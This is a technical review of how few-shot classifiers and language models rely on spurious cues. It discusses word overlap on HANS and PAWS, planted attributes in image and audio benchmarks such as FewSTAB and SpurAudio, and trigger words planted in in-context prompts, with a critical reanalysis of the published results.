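MNLI has 392,702 training pairs of a premise and a hypothesis, labelled as in SNLI (entailment, contradiction or neither). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule "if all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. The rule is therefore right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, which makes word overlap an inherited cue about as reliable as the directors' names in the film archive.

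HANS tests whether classifiers follow the rule of predicting entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. In one pair, the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". All the words match, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. A program generated the 30,000 pairs in HANS from templates, and the premise entails the hypothesis in exactly half of them. A classifier that followed the rule would label all of the entailed pairs correctly and none of the others.

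McCoy and colleagues trained four models on all of MNLI, and in most cases their accuracy on the HANS counterexamples was below 10%. One of the models, BERT, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Untrained human annotators also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed pairs, so their mistakes did not come from the overlap rule.

PAWS applies the same idea to paraphrases. Models are first trained on QQP, a set of about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled as duplicates or not. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same words but ask different things. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) generated such pairs for *PAWS* by swapping words within real sentences, kept those that a language model rated as natural, and had five people judge each pair. BERT trained on QQP scored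 over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS score to 85%, so BERT could learn to use word order, though here it had far more labels than a few-shot task offers.

### What happens as labels are added

These early results come from full-size training sets. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, repeated the test with few labels. They used the fill-in-the-blank method, in which the model, RoBERTa-large, fills a blank between the two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no". They tested the model before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning it on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 examples per label, taking the median score from five random samples at each size.

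The experiments covered three tasks: MNLI, QQP and SNLI. The challenge set for SNLI was the Scramble Test, which contains comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" followed by the same sentence with the two people swapped.

| Training task and challenge set | In-distribution score, no labels | In-distribution score, 512 per label | Challenge score, no labels | Challenge score, 512 per label |
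|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP, PAWS | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| SNLI, Scramble Test | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |

On all three tasks, fine-tuning raised the in-distribution score and lowered the challenge score. The HANS score averages very uneven results. On the pairs that test the most general form of overlap, with the words in any order, median accuracy on counterexamples fell below 10%, while accuracy on entailed pairs reached 100%.

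More labelled examples made matters worse, probably because counterexamples to the rule are so rare. By McCoy and colleagues' count, a random sample of 48 MNLI pairs (16 per label) contains 0.03 counterexamples on average. A sample of 1,536 pairs (512 per label) contains about one, alongside eight pairs that support the rule. Pairs with partial overlap may also reinforce the rule, but more weakly.

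A larger sample also means more training steps, so Utama and colleagues tested whether the extra steps explained the lower HANS score. They trained on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes through the data, and on 512 per label for one to nine. In both cases, accuracy on counterexamples dropped within the first few passes and then levelled off. At the same number of steps, the smaller sample still gave the higher HANS score. They concluded that the amount of data mattered more than the length of training.

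The decline may not always be gradual. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) fine-tuned the same model with 16 examples per label and tested it on all of HANS. After training on MNLI, the model got 98.7% of the entailed pairs and 7.4% of the counterexamples right, an average of 53%, which is slightly below what Utama and colleagues found with 32 times as many labels. After training on SNLI, the figures were 91.3% and 31.7%. The two studies used different prompts and training settings, and Kavumba and colleagues averaged only three runs, so it isn't clear which difference matters. But 16 labels per class can evidently be enough to produce nearly complete reliance on overlap.

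The effect of sample size was easier to see for a weaker cue. Kavumba and colleagues also used COPA, which asks the model to pick the more plausible cause or effect from two options. Some COPA questions can be solved from the wording of the options alone. With 8 training examples in total, the model scored 79.1% on those questions and 77.4% on the rest. With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% and 80.0%. The gap was negligible up to 32 examples and then grew, but the estimates are rough because each size had only three runs.

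### Has fine-tuning erased what the model knew?

Utama and colleagues interpreted their results as forgetting, in which fine-tuning on a small sample overwrites useful knowledge about word order from pretraining. As evidence, they showed that penalizing weights for moving away from their pretrained values recovers part of the lost performance.

The high zero-shot scores may simply reflect a bias towards answering "no" in models that have seen no labels. Since "no" is the correct answer for the counterexample pairs, a model with this bias would look robust without understanding anything. Fine-tuning would remove the bias and lower the challenge score.

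This explanation fits PAWS well. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) reports that non-duplicates make up 71.8% of PAWS test pairs and 63.2% of QQP's. Utama and colleagues label both columns as F1, which combines the share of true duplicates a classifier finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. That label is doubtful for PAWS. A classifier that called every pair a duplicate would get an F1 of 44 and an accuracy of 28%, so the fine-tuned model's 29.6 looks much more like an accuracy.

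The zero-shot score of 51.8% may not reflect any knowledge of word order, since always answering "not a duplicate" would score 71.8%. Answering at random, with "duplicate" chosen about a third of the time, would match the model's zero-shot F1 on QQP and score about 57% on PAWS. The other pretrained models that Utama and colleagues tried also suggest this. Before fine-tuning, the smaller version of BERT scored 50.8 on PAWS and the larger one 33.4, which would be surprising if the score measured knowledge of word order.

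Half the pairs in HANS are entailed, so guessing without reading them would score 50% on average, even with a preference for one answer. Without labelled examples, RoBERTa-large scored 62.6% with one prompt and between 61.3% and 62.0% with three others that used quite different words for the labels. The model could therefore distinguish some entailed pairs from counterexamples before fine-tuning.

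The fine-tuned model may still have that ability, because a lower decision threshold could by itself reduce accuracy to 54.8%. Suppose the model gives each HANS pair an entailment score, and the scores for entailed pairs and for counterexamples follow two bell curves of equal width. If a threshold midway between the curves gives 62.6% accuracy, then lowering it until 99% of entailed pairs pass leaves only about 5% of counterexamples correctly classified. Average accuracy falls to 52%, although the model ranks the pairs exactly as well as before. Testing whether it lost the ability would require comparing how well it ranks the pairs before and after fine-tuning, but Utama and colleagues reported only accuracies.

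However, a general lean towards "yes" can't explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour. It classified 84.3% of MNLI pairs correctly, which would be impossible if it called everything entailment. It must lean towards entailment more strongly when overlap is high, which means it relies on the cue. So there is good evidence, at least for HANS, that few-shot fine-tuning increases reliance on overlap, but the claim that fine-tuning destroys knowledge remains unproven.

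McCoy and colleagues favoured the opposite view about BERT, that it could still tell subjects from objects but had not learned from MNLI how this distinction bears on entailment. Other tests had shown that BERT can make the distinction, and they thought training on MNLI, a much smaller corpus than BERT's pretraining data, was unlikely to have substantially changed that. The weight penalty doesn't help choose between the two views, because it would also limit how far the threshold can move.

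### A few hundred counterexamples in a large training set

Later models did better on HANS when trained on all of MNLI. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, traced the improvement to a small number of training pairs. They found 727 pairs in MNLI that resemble HANS counterexamples, fewer than one in 500. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, so the two groups must have used different criteria.

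When trained on the full set, RoBERTa-large averaged 77.1% on HANS, while a network without pretraining averaged 49.9%. Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment training pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change accuracy.

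BERT trained on QQP and several related datasets scored 45.9% on PAWS. Removing 228 QQP pairs (about 0.06% of QQP) that had complete overlap but were not duplicates lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps a model learn from rare counterexamples but doesn't help it extrapolate to patterns missing from its training data. This is a problem for few-shot classifiers, because their training sets may be too small to include any counterexamples. Even using the higher count of 727, a sample of 16 MNLI pairs per label has less than a one in ten chance of containing one.

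Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) were more optimistic in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, again using full-size training sets. They compared models after one and six passes through MNLI, testing them only on the HANS pairs for the most general form of overlap. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on counterexamples from accuracy on pairs where the cue gives the correct label, and treated a smaller difference as less reliance on the cue.

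| Model | Passes through MNLI | Accuracy where the cue is right | Accuracy on counterexamples | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

For RoBERTa-large the improvement is real, because accuracy on counterexamples rose by 11 points with almost no loss elsewhere. But the difference alone can mislead. For BERT-base, the difference shrank by 75 points while the average rose by only two or three. The model mostly just answered "entailment" less often and got little better at telling when that answer was right.

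The gains were also much smaller on PAWS. After six passes through QQP, RoBERTa-large classified 94.8% of the PAWS duplicates and 23.9% of the counterexamples correctly. The best model in the study, ELECTRA-large, had an overall accuracy of 56.6%.

Longer training helped in these experiments but not in Utama and colleagues' few-shot runs, probably because the full training sets contain hundreds of counterexamples. Tu and colleagues observed that a model takes longer to fit these counterexamples than the other pairs, so stopping early leaves them unlearned. A few-shot sample usually contains no counterexamples to learn, however long the model trains.

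### Larger models and in-context learning

Model size might still help without counterexamples. Mosbach and colleagues tested this with seven OPT language models, trained on the same data and ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They also wanted to settle a dispute over whether in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found that it was, but had compared in-context learning in very large models with fine-tuning in much smaller ones, often on full datasets.

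Mosbach and colleagues gave both methods the same models and the same number of examples. The main experiment used 16 examples, eight per label, and drew ten random samples for each setting. The training tasks were RTE, the smaller entailment task, and MNLI without its "neither" label. The test set was again the general-overlap part of HANS.

When the best checkpoint in each training run was chosen by in-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning and in-context learning scored within about three points of each other on HANS for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. At 6.7 and 13 billion, fine-tuning was ahead by 11 or 12 points after training on RTE and by 8 or 9 after training on MNLI. At 30 billion, neither method was clearly better. When the RTE comparison was repeated with Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning again did as well as in-context learning or better at every size.

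This undermines the claim that in-context learning is inherently more robust, but it doesn't show that either method is robust. On HANS, where chance is 50%, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% with RTE examples in its prompt and 56.7% with MNLI examples. The differences that Mosbach and colleagues reported imply that the best fine-tuned models averaged about 64% and 61%, respectively. Results also varied a lot between samples. With MNLI examples in the prompt, only four of the ten runs of the largest model did well on HANS.

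Mosbach and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning beats in-context learning at 30 billion parameters. On HANS, this depends on how they chose the stopping point. When they chose the checkpoint with the best HANS score in each run, fine-tuning led by 6 points with RTE and 10 with MNLI. Someone with only 16 labels would not have that score. They showed that 50 labelled challenge examples are enough to find a good stopping point, but that is three times the size of the training sample, and it requires knowing the cue in advance. Even when they chose by in-distribution accuracy, they used validation sets far larger than the training sample.

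Mosbach and colleagues' results on sample size seem to contradict those of Utama and colleagues. Larger OPT models became more accurate on HANS as the training sample grew towards 128 examples. The smallest models' accuracy on HANS stayed low while their in-distribution accuracy improved, much as it had for RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters. Mosbach and colleagues therefore attributed the disagreement to model size. This is plausible, but their largest sample had 64 examples per label, so they didn't test sizes between 64 and 512.

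The gains in larger models are also hard to reconcile with Tu and colleagues' account. A random sample of 128 MNLI pairs usually contains no counterexample with complete overlap, so the larger models must have got the ability elsewhere, most likely from pretraining. Bandel and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. Before any fine-tuning, larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa were better than smaller ones at predicting words, by 4% to 8% in common kinds of sentence and by 15% to 33% in unusual ones.

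Of the 70 fine-tuned OPT models, only 10 did better on QQP than always giving the more common answer, so the models' PAWS scores provide little evidence of which cue they used.

All these models are from before 2025, so the results are not a guide to current systems. HANS is still in use. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports HANS accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, and treats accuracy on the non-entailed pairs as its key measure of reliance on shallow rules. But no known study has repeated Utama and colleagues' experiment, with zero to 512 labels per class, on a model from 2025 or 2026. If reliance on overlap keeps falling as models get larger, current models should rely on it much less, though the weak results on PAWS are a reason not to assume this.

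### Limits of challenge sets

As with worst-group accuracy, someone has to suspect a cue before testing for it. A perfect score on HANS would not show whether a classifier relies on directors' names in film reviews, and it might not even rule out a closely related cue. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues pointed out that a model could fit these 133 pairs by learning another spurious cue, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation.

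HANS sentences are also artificial. They come from 30 templates with a small vocabulary and average about nine words. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, they all quickly reached 100%. The same models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more varied, even with almost 12,000 training pairs. A high score on HANS after training on similar examples may therefore mean only that the model has learned the templates. For example, McCoy and colleagues added most types of HANS pair to BERT's training data but left out passive sentences with entailment, and BERT got 0% on the missing type. They suggested that BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, because the added pairs still included many passive sentences without entailment.

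A low score can also be ambiguous. Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on PAWS fell as sentences got longer and their grammar more complex, so some errors may come from the difficulty of the sentences rather than the cue. Comparing accuracy on counterexamples with accuracy on equally complex pairs where the cue is right helps to separate these causes, but many of these studies report only an overall score for PAWS.

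A challenge-set score also does not predict accuracy in use. As with the film classifier, that accuracy depends on how common counterexamples are in the new source. In data like MNLI, a classifier that got every counterexample wrong would lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

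## Experiments with planted cues: images, audio and prompts

Planting a cue lets researchers control how well it predicts the label. They pick a property for each class, fill the support set with examples that have it, and break the link between property and class in the query set. A challenge set instead tests for a cue that is already in the training data. HANS, for example, can reveal that a classifier relies on word overlap, but researchers did not choose how well overlap predicts entailment in MNLI.

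For the film archive, the support set could contain eight positive reviews of Spielberg films and eight negative reviews of Seagal films. One query set keeps this pairing of director and sentiment, and another reverses it. If the two query sets are equally hard in every other way, any difference in accuracy comes from the directors' names. Matching the difficulty is easier with sound, which a program can mix, than with photographs, which researchers usually have to select.

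### Selecting photographs by their captions

Zheng and colleagues' procedure, FewSTAB, plants cues only by choosing which photographs to use. A vision-language model writes a caption for every image in an existing test collection, and another program extracts the nouns and adjectives from each caption as that image's attributes. This produced 1,111 different attributes for the test images of miniImageNet, a standard few-shot collection.

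To build a task, FewSTAB draws five classes and picks one attribute for each, such as "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls. All the vases in the support set are then blue, and all the bowls are green. Query images lack the attribute picked for their own class and, where the collection has enough such images, have one picked for another class, as a green vase does. FewSTAB gives priority to query images with few other common attributes, so that a classifier can't rely on another cue that still predicts the class.

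Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods, all with the same small image network. Each method trained on many labelled images, then learned new classes from one or five labelled images per class. The scores below are worst-class accuracies on miniImageNet. Ordinary tasks use randomly drawn images.

| Method | How it learns a new class | 1-shot, ordinary | 1-shot, planted | 5-shot, ordinary | 5-shot, planted |
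|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | a few gradient steps | 14.4% | 10.4% | 25.4% | 14.8% |
| BOIL | a few gradient steps | 14.9% | 12.5% | 15.2% | 13.1% |
| LEO | a few gradient steps | 21.4% | 14.3% | 41.3% | 26.3% |
| ProtoNet | comparison with support images | 22.0% | 14.0% | 52.0% | 32.1% |
| DN4 | comparison with support images | 19.3% | 12.4% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| R2D2 | comparison with support images | 26.5% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
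| CAN | comparison with support images | 26.0% | 17.4% | 54.2% | 36.4% |
| RENet | comparison with support images | 28.9% | 19.1% | 56.5% | 36.2% |
| Baseline++ | new head on a trained encoder | 23.2% | 15.3% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| RFS | new head on a trained encoder | 27.1% | 18.0% | 55.7% | 36.9% |

All ten methods scored lower on the tasks with planted cues in all three image collections. At five shots, the average drop was 15 points on miniImageNet, 26 on the larger tieredImageNet and 15 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

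Most of the drop on miniImageNet came from attributes associated with the wrong class. When query images only lacked their own class's attribute, the average drop was 5.1 points. It rose to 13.3 when they also had another class's attribute, and to 15.1 when FewSTAB also avoided images with many other common attributes. A test that only removes the cue could therefore miss much of a classifier's reliance on it.

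The drop was larger at five shots than at one in 28 of 30 comparisons. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the cue being clearer when the support set has more examples. One photograph of a blue vase has many properties besides its colour, but five photographs of different blue vases have few other properties in common.

However, the one-shot scores had little room to fall. Random guessing would score about 9%, because the measure counts only the worst of five classes. ProtoNet, the class-average classifier, lost a similar share of its score at one shot (36%) and at five (38%), so the larger drop in points at five shots may mostly reflect a higher starting score.

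The planted tasks also use different photographs from the ordinary ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the cue. A photograph of a vase that lacks a common attribute of vases and has few other recognisable features may just be unusual. Five support images that share an attribute are also less varied than five random ones, which could lower accuracy even if the classifier ignored the attribute. Testing the same query images with several support sets, only some of which contain a planted cue, would help separate these effects.

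Methods that did well on ordinary tasks also did well on tasks with planted cues. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.90 and 1.00, so FewSTAB gives little reason to choose a different method. The size of the drop can be misleading, since BOIL had the smallest drop at five shots (2.1 points) but also the lowest score on the tasks with planted cues.

*MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 175,637 photographs with labelled backgrounds, covering 100 classes in 155 contexts, such as a dog in snow, in autumn or on a rock. Researchers can train a classifier on some contexts and test it on others. The test classes don't occur in the training data, so the cue comes mainly from the 156,666 photographs that train the encoder, whereas FewSTAB plants its cue in the few support images. Zhang and colleagues report that existing few-shot methods perform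 significantly worse under this shift.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that the collection contains unusually strong spurious correlations is weaker. They used CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, to measure how closely each image matches its class name. The average similarity was 0.142, compared with 0.164 to 0.266 for 17 other collections. They attribute the low value to distracting backgrounds. But Quick Draw, a collection of line drawings with no backgrounds, scores only 0.168, so low similarity can have other causes.

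Both image benchmarks date from 2024, and FewSTAB's main results come from a small network trained on images of 84 by 84 pixels, so the results on both are a poor guide to current image encoders. Later work on audio tested whether large pretrained encoders solve the problem.

### Changing the background of a sound

*SpurAudio* combines recordings from five public datasets. Two annotators assigned four unrelated backgrounds to each of 38 target sounds. They paired pig sounds, for example, with church bells, an idling engine, rain and a siren. A program trims or pads the target and background recordings to five seconds, sets the background 8 decibels quieter than the target, and adds the two together. The researchers chose 8 decibels because in field measurements most everyday sounds were between 2 and 14 decibels louder than their background. Annotators then checked the mixtures for backgrounds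 that were inaudible, too loud or too similar to the target. The final collection contains 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures.

Each test task uses five of the eight target sounds left out of the training data, which include a crow, a chainsaw and a sneeze. The classifier gets one or five labelled clips per class and then classifies ten new clips of each. In matched tasks, each class has the same set of backgrounds in the new clips as in the labelled ones. In mismatched tasks, the backgrounds for each class change, and a new clip may have a background that appeared with another class in the labelled clips.

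A class-average classifier with a four-layer encoder scored 52.1% on matched tasks and 49.8% on mismatched ones at one shot. At five shots, it scored 71.9% and 61.2%. The one-shot gap of 2.3 points is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it could be noise, but the five-shot gap of 10.8 points is too large to be noise.

The researchers tested 26 methods and variants on this network, and all of them lost accuracy on mismatched tasks at five shots. At one shot, three of the methods did marginally better on mismatched tasks, so the researchers' conclusion that the gap appears in every family of methods and at every number of shots is slightly too strong.

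For three methods, the researchers also tried 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 labelled clips per class. As the number of clips grew, the gap widened, then levelled off. This is consistent with averaging, which preserves whatever a class's examples have in common.

The experiment's design may also contribute to the smaller gap in one-shot tasks. If a task draws evenly on a class's four backgrounds, a matched query has the same background as the single support clip a quarter of the time. With five support clips, at least one has the query's background about 76% of the time. The cue is therefore much weaker in a one-shot task, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that classifiers resist strong cues when they have only one example.

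A control with background-free queries helps rule out the explanation that some backgrounds drown out the target sound. The support clips kept their usual backgrounds, but the query clips contained only the target. Accuracy was higher than in mismatched tasks and lower than in matched ones. A clean recording should be easier to recognise than one with rain behind it, so the matched backgrounds must have helped the classifiers. Part of the drop in accuracy from matched tasks may also be because the clean clips, unlike the support clips, had no background.

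Louder backgrounds widened the gap, as did a harder version of the test, in which every background in a class's support set also appears in the queries of all the other classes.

### Larger encoders and heads that see the whole batch

The small network could explain the result, so the researchers repeated the test with large pretrained encoders, keeping each encoder frozen and changing only the head. One encoder was CLAP, which was trained on recordings paired with written descriptions. With five labelled clips per class, a class-average head on CLAP scored 95.3% on matched tasks and 87.0% on mismatched ones.

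Extra labels helped much less on the mismatched tasks. Going from one to five clips per class cut the error rate from 11.0% to 4.7% with matched backgrounds, but only from 14.8% to 13.0% with mismatched ones. Someone who looked only at matched data would overestimate how much the extra labels help when backgrounds are mismatched.

The best head, Proto-LP, also starts from class averages, then compares the unlabelled queries with one another and spreads labels between similar ones. The table gives five-shot accuracy for both heads. The last column divides the gap for class averages by the gap for Proto-LP.

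| Encoder | Class averages, matched | Class averages, mismatched | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, mismatched | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 4.8 |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 5.4 |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 6.5 |
| HTSAT-CLAP | 93.4% | 84.7% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 2.5 |
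| BEATs | 89.3% | 77.0% | 92.4% | 85.7% | 1.8 |
| PaSST | 61.1% | 55.8% | 61.4% | 55.7% | 0.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 50.8% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 36.6% | 1.0 |

Proto-LP shrinks the gap by a factor of 3.3 to 6.5 across the four encoders in *SpurAudio*'s main comparison, less than the order of magnitude the paper claims. BD-CSPN and ECPE, two similar heads for which the paper makes the same claim, shrink it by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2. Proto-LP's improvement is still substantial. With CLAP, it cuts the error rate on mismatched tasks from 13.0% to 4.3%.

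Proto-LP has an advantage over the class-average head because it uses all 50 unlabelled queries before classifying any of them. In mismatched tasks, those queries include the target sounds with the new backgrounds. The batch also contains exactly ten clips of each class. A detector that has to respond to one sound at a time would have no such batch, and a real recording session might produce 49 clips of dogs and one of a pig. The results therefore support using Proto-LP to sort a large, balanced collection of existing recordings, but they don't show how well it would work in other uses.

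Proto-LP also needs an encoder that already groups the target sounds well. It gave almost no protection with PaSST and wav2vec 2.0, which reached only 61% and 51% on matched tasks with class averages. On the four-layer network its gap was only 2.0 points, but its accuracy on mismatched tasks was 54.6%, below the 61.2% of class averages. Access to the batch isn't sufficient. BPA, another head that processes the queries together, had a wider gap than class averages with three of the four main encoders.

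*SpurAudio* concludes that the choice of head matters more than the choice of encoder. This holds for the size of the gap among the four main encoders, but the encoder can matter more for accuracy on mismatched tasks. With CLAP, the best and worst of 11 heads differ by 14.5 points, while the class-average head scores from 39.2% to 87.4% depending on the encoder.

The large encoders also had an advantage because their pretraining data covered the sounds in the test, such as crows and chainsaws, which were new only to the classifier head. The encoders' high scores may not extend to sounds missing from pretraining, such as an unusual fault in a particular machine.

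### Does the background change a vector's length or its direction?

The researchers explain their results by what a background does to a clip's vector. They argue that it makes the vector shorter but barely changes its direction, and that the direction carries the class. Heads that use ordinary distance are sensitive to length, while heads that use only the angle between vectors are not. For a query vector $q$ and a class average $p$ at an angle $\theta$,

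$$\lVert q-p\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert\cos\theta.$$

Suppose the average vector for crows has length 80 and the average vector for pigs has length 50. The vector for a clip of a crow has length 83, with a cosine of 0.93 to the crow average and 0.85 to the pig average. Its squared distances to the two averages are 939 and 2,334, so the classifier labels the clip "crow". If a background shortens the vector to 45 without changing its direction, the squared distances become 1,729 and 700, and the label changes to "pig". A head that used only the cosine would label the clip "crow" both times.

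This works only because the two averages differ in length. If they were equally long, the nearer one would always be the one with the higher cosine similarity to the query, so shortening the query would not change which was nearer.

To test the idea, the researchers compared clips with and without a background in 15 versions of the four-layer network. In the version trained with class averages, adding a background shortened the average vector from 83.3 to 58.7, but the cosine between a clip and the clean average of its class fell only from 0.938 to 0.928. The other 14 versions showed the same pattern, and the cosine never fell by more than 0.025.

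These measurements don't explain the gap between matched and mismatched tasks, because every clip has a background in both kinds of task. If all backgrounds shortened vectors by the same amount, the support and query vectors would shrink together. To produce the gap, different backgrounds would have to affect vectors differently, and the comparison with clean clips doesn't test that. A clip's cosine to the other classes may also have changed, even though its cosine to its own class stayed nearly constant.

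If the explanation is right, a head that ignores length should have a smaller gap. On the four-layer network at five shots, Baseline++, which classifies by cosine similarity and so ignores length, has a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 12.7 for Baseline, a similar head that uses length. But Baseline++ is less accurate than Baseline on both matched and mismatched tasks. Its gap is also slightly wider than Baseline's on a deeper network, ResNet-12 (11.2 points compared with 10.8), and with all four of the main large encoders.

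*SpurAudio* acknowledges that the background affects the direction of ResNet-12's embeddings as well as their length. The results for the large encoders suggest the same, although the paper also attributes those gaps to length. Proto-LP's advantage probably comes mainly from using the unlabelled queries.

### Planted words in prompts

Planting a cue is easy with in-context learning because the support set is text in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts with four labelled examples in total. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They added it to the end of every example with one of the two labels, then added it to test examples with the other label.

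OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, classified 96.0% of film reviews correctly with an ordinary prompt. Its accuracy fell to 75.4% with the planted word and 62.3% with the planted sentence. The accuracy of OPT-1.3B fell from 90.1% to 84.3% with the word and 68.3% with the sentence.

Two controls suggest that the OPT models learned the association from the prompt. Their accuracy fell substantially only when the trigger appeared in both the prompt and the test examples. It changed by less than 5 points when the trigger was only in the prompt, and by less than 4 when it was only in the test examples.

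Tang and colleagues chose the ten prompts that did best on a validation set, so their procedure used more labels than the four in each prompt. The loss was similar whether the examples in the prompt gave high or low validation accuracy.

The trigger did the most harm at the end of each example and the least at random positions. This is relevant to real text, where a cue such as a director's name could appear anywhere in a review. Tang and colleagues also tried a cue with no fixed position, by rewriting the examples of one class in Shakespearean or biblical style. Accuracy again fell noticeably, so a model can pick up a cue that runs through a whole text.

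More examples reduced the loss, unlike in the image and audio experiments. Three of the four OPT models lost the most with two examples in the prompt, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost the most with four. The losses were smaller with six and eight. Perhaps the extra reviews made it clearer that the task was to judge sentiment, which the models could already do, but the experiment doesn't test this.

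With eight examples, a trigger in only one of them caused a larger loss than a trigger in four. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that language models detect even rare cues, which may be true but doesn't explain why the rarer cue did more harm.

### Do larger models follow planted cues more?

Tang and colleagues claim that larger models rely more on planted cues. Across four classification datasets and two kinds of trigger, OPT-13B had the largest performance drop of the four OPT models in six of eight comparisons. The three smaller models showed no consistent trend. On product reviews with the planted sentence, OPT-13B had the smallest drop, 34.6 points compared with 49.8 for the smallest model.

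The smaller of the study's two GPT-2 models was guessing even with ordinary prompts, scoring about 50% on reviews, so it had no ability for the cue to disrupt. This weakens the support that the two models seem to give the claim.

Tang and colleagues say the trend also holds for information extraction, where the model has to copy a director's name or a departure date from a text, but their figures for OPT contradict this. They marked the correct names in the prompt with a planted word, then put the word around an actor's name in the test text. OPT-1.3B lost 15.6 points and OPT-13B lost 6.6. On departure dates, the losses were 7.5 and 2.9 points. The evidence for the trend is therefore limited to one model on classification tasks.

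Larger models could plausibly follow planted patterns more closely, since learning from a prompt means finding patterns in it. If a trigger sentence always accompanies one label, using it to predict that label fits every example in the prompt. Mosbach and colleagues found that larger OPT models did better on HANS, but there the cue came from real training data, and the models may have had relevant knowledge from pretraining.

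In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report on a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. One of the 11 winners, "hindsight neglect", has a more natural planted cue. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. In the few worked examples in the prompt, people win the good bets and lose the bad ones, but in the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

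For instance, someone might accept a bet with a 90% chance of losing \$10 and a 10% chance of winning \$20, and win. The expected value is $-0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = -7$ dollars, so the bet was bad, although the examples suggest that winners chose well. The task has 315 questions, and human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every one they checked.

The contest selected tasks because larger models did worse on them, so its winners can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. McKenzie and colleagues report that several winning tasks showed U-shaped scaling on PaLM, a family of Google models: performance fell as model size increased, then recovered in the largest models. They warn that even the direction of a trend among smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

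These prompt experiments predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they don't settle whether those models still follow planted cues. They do show that a new test would need a task the model can do without the cue and a separate score for counterexamples. A model that recovers in ordinary use might still follow the cue when the examples in the prompt leave the task ambiguous.

### An in-context learner trained on image vectors

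Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether training could produce an in-context learner that ignores spurious cues. They trained a transformer with 80 million parameters from scratch, rather than prompting an existing language model, and used vectors from a frozen image encoder in place of words. The model's main task was to sort the birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with up to 512 labelled examples in the context. In each class, 10% of the examples were counterexamples.

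The model at first learned to ignore the examples in its context, because every training sequence posed the same task and it could store the answer in its weights. Its accuracy on its worst group was no higher with 512 examples than with two. Harutyunyan and colleagues then shuffled the positions of the numbers in the vectors, using a new order for each sequence. This forced the model to use its examples, but its accuracy on the worst group remained about 5 points below its accuracy on birds with the usual background.

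That gap was fairly small because of the encoder, DINOv2. A linear classifier trained on 512 of its vectors identified the type of bird with about 95% accuracy and the background with 65%. For an older encoder, ResNet-50, the figures were 85% and 81%. These figures show how much $B$, the strength of the cue relative to the core feature in the max-margin analysis, could differ between real encoders, although they don't estimate it directly.

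Harutyunyan and colleagues then planted a stronger version of the background cue by adding a fixed vector to each image's vector, in one direction for land and the opposite direction for water. The added vector was as long as the average image vector. A model trained to discount the original backgrounds classified every bird with the usual background correctly and every counterexample wrongly, so it had learned to ignore only the original background cue.

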